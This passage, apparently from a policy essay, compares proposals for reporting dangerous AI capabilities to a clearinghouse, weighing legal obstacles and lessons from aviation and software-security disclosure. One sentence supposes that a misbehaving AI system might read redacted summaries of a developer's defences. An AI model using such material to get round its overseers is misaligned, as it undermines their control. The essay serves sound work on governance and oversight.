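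If these accounts are right, the warning reached the top of government within days, much faster than it would have under any of the reporting laws. But it went through personal contacts that few companies have, government and industry had no agreed way to check it, and every customer lost the models for more than two weeks. A chip company that had built its own agent on Fable would have learned that it could lose access to the model by reporting a problem.

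### Five proposals

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) adapts a method that security researchers use to report software flaws. Finders who discover a capability report it to a coordinator, or clearinghouse, which judges how urgent each report is and passes it on to defenders, such as government agencies and AI companies. The defenders then act on the report before the public hears of it.

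The hypothetical chip company, whose agent could extract secret keys from other companies' chips, would report this to the clearinghouse, which would pass the report to a working group on cyber threats. The group would confirm the finding and help the affected chipmakers prepare a fix. If the danger were very severe, the matter would go to the President and the National Security Council.

Kraprayoon and colleagues designed the system to fill four gaps they saw in 2024. Finders had no clear place to send a report unless a 2023 executive order required it. Legal and practical obstacles made finders likely to publish too early or say nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that received the required reports, was neither assigned nor staffed to pass them on. And no agency was clearly responsible for responding to particular AI threats. President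 Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. California and New York have since assigned offices to receive incident reports, but that doesn't fill the gaps for capability findings.

The proposed clearinghouse would cost $8 million a year, three quarters of it for 15 staff, and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Most reports would come from the 5 to 10 companies with the most advanced models, which would have to report by law. Other businesses could report voluntarily, so this is the only one of the five proposals clearly open to the chip company.

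Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred to put the clearinghouse inside BIS, partly because its staff know AI and hardware from running export controls. That choice has looked worse since June 2026, when the government used an export control to take Fable away. Their alternatives include the government's AI safety institute, which might worry companies less because it is not a regulator, and an independent body such as MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government.

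Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) recommends reporting earlier. A precursory capability is a smaller skill that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Apollo, which tests models for deception, would arrange these skills in zones leading up to a red line. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each skill as soon as they found it. The institutes would alert each other and guard the information more closely the nearer the skill was to the red line.

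The scheme applies before release, so it would miss what the chip company built afterwards. A list of precursory skills could still help customers, because an engineer who would never describe a debugging tool as dangerous might recognise an item such as "recovers a secret from a chip without its design files". But experts can list these skills only for threats they have already thought of.

Two proposals from 2026 set out what developers should report about models they use internally. In one, by Delaney and colleagues, the developer would argue that its internal use is safe, then send the regulator a full update within 14 days if a new model or change significantly undermined that argument. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up. The evidence would include the share of software tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete, and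 comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Developers would also have to give the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain anything they left out.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose questions for developers about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Developers would describe how their internal models differ from public ones in important fields, including any step change in a skill such as hacking. They would also report how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. They would answer the questions after any significant change, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

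The list covers models that do "privileged tasks" inside a developer, including maintaining its core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same models. Google's data centre scheduler would probably have qualified. If so, Google would have described this use of AI within about three months, at least to a regulator, whereas the public learned of it after more than a year. Neither proposal covers a customer's own system, although the questions would work quite well in a customer's report.

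Hersman wrote *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) in response to the June order, which she describes as a "pickup game" whose rules government and industry invented as they went. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared staff from government and industry would share classified intelligence. Companies would contribute capability findings and signs of misuse, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The government would tell them what real attackers are trying to do, and the center would test models against those threats, beginning with biology.

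Unlike the other schemes, this two-way exchange could let the chip company learn whether a hostile state is looking for the same keys, and let intelligence officers learn that an AI agent can find them. However, the center would begin with developers of frontier models and a small group of cleared US citizens, so a customer would have to report its finding through a developer until the center admitted other companies.

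| Proposal | Who reports | Who receives the report | When | Open to an industrial customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon and colleagues | Leading developers by law, others by choice | Clearinghouse | When they find a capability | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Developers | AI safety institutes | At once, before release | No |
| Delaney and colleagues | Developers | Regulators, with a public summary | Within 14 days of a significant change, otherwise quarterly | No |
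| Charnock and colleagues | Developers | The public, regulators and trusted third parties | After a significant change, or every 90 days | No |
| Hersman | Developers of frontier models | Classified center | Day to day | Only through a developer at first |

### Why a company would stay silent

**Trade secrets.** A report can expose a secret project. If the chip company warns a rival that an agent can extract its keys, the rival also learns that such an agent exists. A first report can leave out most of the sensitive details, because the clearinghouse needs to know what the system can do, how reliably and at what cost, but not how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties and publish only a summary, in some cases after a delay. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted this kind of arrangement,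 each giving METR access to its most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

These remedies would probably be enough to get a first warning from the chip company, but not to fix the problem, because the affected chipmaker needs to see the method. A third party could pass the method on without naming the source, but if only five companies in the world could have found it, the chipmaker might guess which one did.

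A report could also expose a company to liability, because it is proof of what the company knew and when. If thieves later used the same method, their victims' lawyers would ask why the chip company had waited a week. Its engineers may also have broken a licence that forbids taking other companies' products apart. Hersman recommends legal protection for companies that report in good faith (a "safe harbour") and a bar on regulators and police using the information the center receives.

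A government promise would not stop the other chipmaker from suing, so the protection would have to come from a law that also covers private lawsuits. That law should not protect a company that used the keys to steal a rival's designs. Such a company would therefore stay silent whatever the scheme offered, and only inspection or a whistleblower would expose it.

**Antitrust law.** Competitors who exchange information may face an antitrust investigation, even if their purpose is safety. This is the easiest obstacle to remove. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department published a statement on sharing information about cyber threats, which Hersman cites as evidence that a well-designed scheme can avoid the problem. She proposes that companies send data to the center instead of to each other, and that the center combine it anonymously. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest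 a legal safe harbor or a letter from the Commission promising not to act.

Those measures should be enough for technical facts, such as which kinds of chip are vulnerable, but would give companies much less protection if they went on to agree which products to delay or which customers to refuse.

**Export-control law** can make it illegal to share technical information about weapons, and some information about advanced technology, with foreigners. Hersman points out that a laboratory that passes on a controlled finding risks civil penalties and criminal charges, so staying silent is safer. Confirming a finding can also be a crime, for example if the only way to check a recipe for a banned substance is to make it.

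Using a trusted third party doesn't solve this, because sending it the information may itself be illegal, especially if it employs foreign nationals. The chip company's lawyers would want a written exemption for reports to a named office, which Hersman thinks may require legislation. The exemption would also have to say whether that office could share the reports abroad. Without that permission, AI safety institutes could not alert each other in the way Apollo suggests.

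The chip company could lose access because the government restricts the model, as it did in June, or because the developer closes the company's account for breaking its rules on hacking. A developer can promise not to punish customers who report in good faith. The government can't promise to leave a dangerous model on sale, but it could keep its response proportionate, perhaps by blocking one function or letting the company finish existing work under supervision. Officials showed that they could restore access in stages when they cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders before other users, and they could have started with partial restrictions.

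As a rough example of how these fears combine, suppose the chip company thinks there is a 5% chance that its finding will come out anyway, and that having hidden it would then cost $100 million. The expected cost of silence is $5 million. Reporting would cost $0.5 million in staff and legal time. The company also estimates that reporting carries a 10% chance of a leak that would cost it $50 million, and a 5% chance of losing the model for 18 days at $1 million a day. These risks add $5 million and $0.9 million, which brings the expected cost of reporting to $6.4 million, so the company stays silent.

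Guaranteed access to the model would lower that cost only to $5.5 million, and the company would still not report. A third party trusted enough to cut the chance of a leak to 4% would lower it to $3.4 million, and the company would report. It would also report if whistleblowers or inspections raised the chance of exposure to 10%, because silence would then cost $10 million. The figures are invented, and a company that could not work without the model would worry more about losing access. But the example shows why a remedy that addresses only a minor fear may not change a company's decision.

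### Lessons from aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before anyone else can use a report. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The programme has received more than two million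 reports, including roughly 100,000 annually in recent years.

This history is a strong argument against putting a clearinghouse for AI capabilities inside BIS. NASA's system offered pilots the same basic bargain as the FAA's but was separate from the regulator, and pilots used it. However, immunity is valuable to pilots because they need a licence to work. The chip company needs no licence to use AI, so a similar offer would be worth much less to it. Its engineers may also fail to recognise a dangerous capability, whereas pilots know what a near miss looks like.

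Aviation has a second system that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Airlines record data from ordinary flights and pool it with other safety information in a programme called ASIAS. MITRE operates the programme, which began in 2007. By the mid-2010s, more than 40 airlines were taking part, accounting for about 99% of US commercial airline operations. Each airline can compare itself with the rest without seeing a named competitor's results, and the participants have agreed not to use the data to punish anyone.

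The high participation in ASIAS shows that competitors will pool sensitive data if a neutral body holds it and they all get something back. The number of lives ASIAS has saved is harder to estimate. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, but most of that decline came before the program existed, and better equipment and training contributed.

The nearest equivalent in AI to pooled flight data would be for companies to retest each new model on their own past problems and pool the success rates. A sudden rise at several chip companies would then be visible even if no engineer had thought it worth reporting. But the results would be harder to compare than flight data, because each company would choose its own problems, whereas aircraft record much the same measurements on every flight. Chip companies may also be less willing to share than airlines,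 because the ability that the pool would reveal may be a company's competitive advantage. Airlines seldom compete on safety, since one airline's crash frightens everyone's passengers.

### Lessons from software security

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maker privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix them. By its own count, it reported 376 flaws under this deadline from 2019 to 2021, and the makers fixed 351 (93%) of them. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021.

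The makers didn't have to volunteer, because Project Zero would publish whether they cooperated or not. The researchers who found flaws had reason to take part, because reporting one often earns a payment or professional credit. By contrast, a company with a newly capable AI agent makes its money by keeping the method secret, and no outside researcher can threaten to publish something that only the company knows.

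A capability also can't be patched like a program. Other chipmakers could try to fix the flaws that the chip company's agent found, but the agent may find new ones the next day. A biological capability may have no fix at all, so publishing the details automatically after 90 days would be reckless. A better model is Project Zero's practice, begun in 2025, of announcing within a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the product but giving no technical details. A clearinghouse could similarly tell chipmakers that AI agents had become much better at extracting keys, without revealing the method.

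Legal protection alone has not kept companies sharing information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of cyberattacks from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and Hersman would like something similar for AI. Yet the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of signs shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one large contributor left. An AI clearinghouse that relied on a few developers would be just as vulnerable to losing one of them.

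### Could reports do harm?

A collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would attract spies. Even a short notice could help an attacker by revealing that something is possible, which may be the hardest thing to find out. Delaney and colleagues warn that a malicious insider could exploit a description of a developer's defences against insider threats, so they would send that part to regulators in a separate confidential annex. They also advise developers redacting public summaries to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read them.

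The clearinghouse can reduce the danger by collecting less. The chip company's first report might state only the type of target, the success rate and the cost. If the clearinghouse considered the report serious, a specialist could visit the company and watch the agent work, so the method would stay at the company. This would be slower than sending everything at once, but anyone who broke into the clearinghouse would find little to use. A public scheme for biology would need even tighter limits than one for chips.

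Too many reports could also keep the scheme from revealing gains early. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used program curl, said in mid-2025 that only about 5% of the year's security reports to the project had described real vulnerabilities, while about 20% were worthless AI-written text. In 2024, the US government's National Vulnerability Database fell thousands of entries behind after it cut back its analysis of new flaws. An AI clearinghouse would probably have both invalid reports and a backlog, because customers can easily mistake one lucky result for a new ability.

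The proposed staff of 15 could provide about 3,300 working days a year. With 1,000 reports, they would have 3.3 days for each, just over the three specialist-days that a thorough check took in the earlier example. With 10,000 reports, they would have less than three hours for each. They could instead spend half an hour sorting each of the 10,000, which would take 625 days and leave time for about 890 thorough checks. This works if a standard form makes half an hour enough and if most of the 15 are specialists who can do the checks. The second condition is optimistic because the office also needs lawyers and managers.

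Large companies would find any scheme easier to use. A $50,000 legal review is a small expense for a large chipmaker but a serious one for a start-up with 20 employees. If members of a classified center receive warnings first, they can protect themselves before outsiders know about the threat. Companies might also use reports against competitors. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and develops its own. Nothing public suggests that it acted in bad faith, but a less scrupulous company in its position could exaggerate a finding to get a rival's product withdrawn.

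The clearinghouse can limit these advantages by offering a free, simple form and sending every affected company the same basic warning at the same time. Anyone who flies can use NASA's system, including the owner of a single small plane. Officials should also have an independent specialist reproduce a finding before they restrict a model, unless the danger is too urgent for them to wait. In June, that check might have settled whether the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintained.

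### Law, goodwill or contract

A **voluntary** clearinghouse could open quickly and accept reports from anyone. Its most likely users would be companies with little to lose, such as a business that found a flaw in somebody else's product and wanted it fixed. Companies with a valuable secret would not report it. Voluntary reports would therefore be useful warnings but a poor measure of how common dangerous capabilities are.

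A mandatory scheme could reach reluctant companies, at least where the government could detect a failure to report. But requiring every business that uses AI to report would bring in the weak reports described earlier, and in most cases nobody could check whether a business that reported nothing had found nothing. A narrower law could require a developer to forward a credible finding from a customer to the clearinghouse within 72 hours. In the invented case, the chip company told the developer on March 8, so officials would have known by March 11, nine days before the developer discovered the theft. They could not have replaced the chips by then, but they could have warned the banks to watch for stolen keys.

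Such a law does nothing if the customer never tells the developer. Contracts could fill that gap. Developers already set conditions for using their models, and they could require large business customers to tell them within seven days if a system shows an ability on a specified list. The list might include finding exploitable flaws in other companies' products or planning the production of a banned chemical. In return, the developer would promise confidentiality and continued access to customers who report honestly. The contracts would also cover customers in other countries, without waiting for their governments to legislate.

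The developer's own interests are the main weakness of this arrangement. Bad news about a model could reduce sales or bring another order like the one in June, so a developer might prefer not to ask. Customers could reasonably fear that the developer, which may design chips itself, would learn from their reports. They could avoid the condition by switching to an open-weight model, as some have done over data retention. A contract also cannot protect anyone from export-control law or a lawsuit by a third company.

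| Scheme | Whom it could reach | Reason to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Anyone | Getting a problem fixed, legal protection | Companies with valuable secrets stay away |
| Mandatory for all users | Every company within the country | Fear of penalties | Too many weak reports, and silence is hard to detect |
| Mandatory forwarding by developers | A few large developers | Fear of penalties | Depends on customers telling the developer |
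| Contractual | Business customers of closed models | Keeping access to the model | Developers may not want to ask |

Contracts and a forwarding law would work better together than either would alone. The contracts would bring findings from customers to developers, and the law would require developers to pass them to the clearinghouse. If the customer took all seven days and the developer all 72 hours, the clearinghouse would learn of a finding ten days after its discovery. Under quarterly reports, it would wait about six weeks on average, even if the reports covered customers.

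Customers who distrust the developer should be able to satisfy their contract by reporting directly to the clearinghouse. A neutral organization such as NASA or MITRE would be a better host for the clearinghouse than an agency that can withdraw a model. Congress would need to grant a legal exemption before companies could safely send the host controlled information. Until then, developers could start with the contract and agree in advance which independent evaluator would check a customer's finding.

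Even if every company complied fully, the scheme would reveal only the gains that engineers recognise. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify what a report leaves out. A clearinghouse could check for both problems by retesting at a random sample of companies and comparing the results with the reports it receives. If it kept finding large unreported gains, it would know that the scheme was failing, and roughly how badly.
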